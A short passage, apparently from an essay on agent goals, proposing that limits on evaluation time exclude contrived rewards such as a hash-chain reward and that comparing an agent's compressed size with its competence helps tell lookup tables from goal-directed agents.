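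Logical depth could identify a different kind of contrived goal. A reward for matching the hash chain takes only about 5,000 bits to describe and predicts 10,000 actions, so a penalty for length doesn't exclude it. But checking a single action takes a million hashes. Natural goals such as winning a game or reaching an exit are usually quick to check, even when they are hard to achieve. A limit on evaluation time would therefore exclude the hash-chain reward and keep most of the goals an observer cares about.

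Complexity could also help screen out lookup tables. An observer who can inspect an agent's code or weights could compare their compressed size with the number of situations the agent handles well, since a table needs an entry for each one. A record of one game is not enough, because Shah's two noughts-and-crosses players make the same moves. The size comparison would make a robot that needs 10,000 bits of door codes look like a table, so a large compressed size is a reason to try the agent in new situations before deciding that it has no goal.
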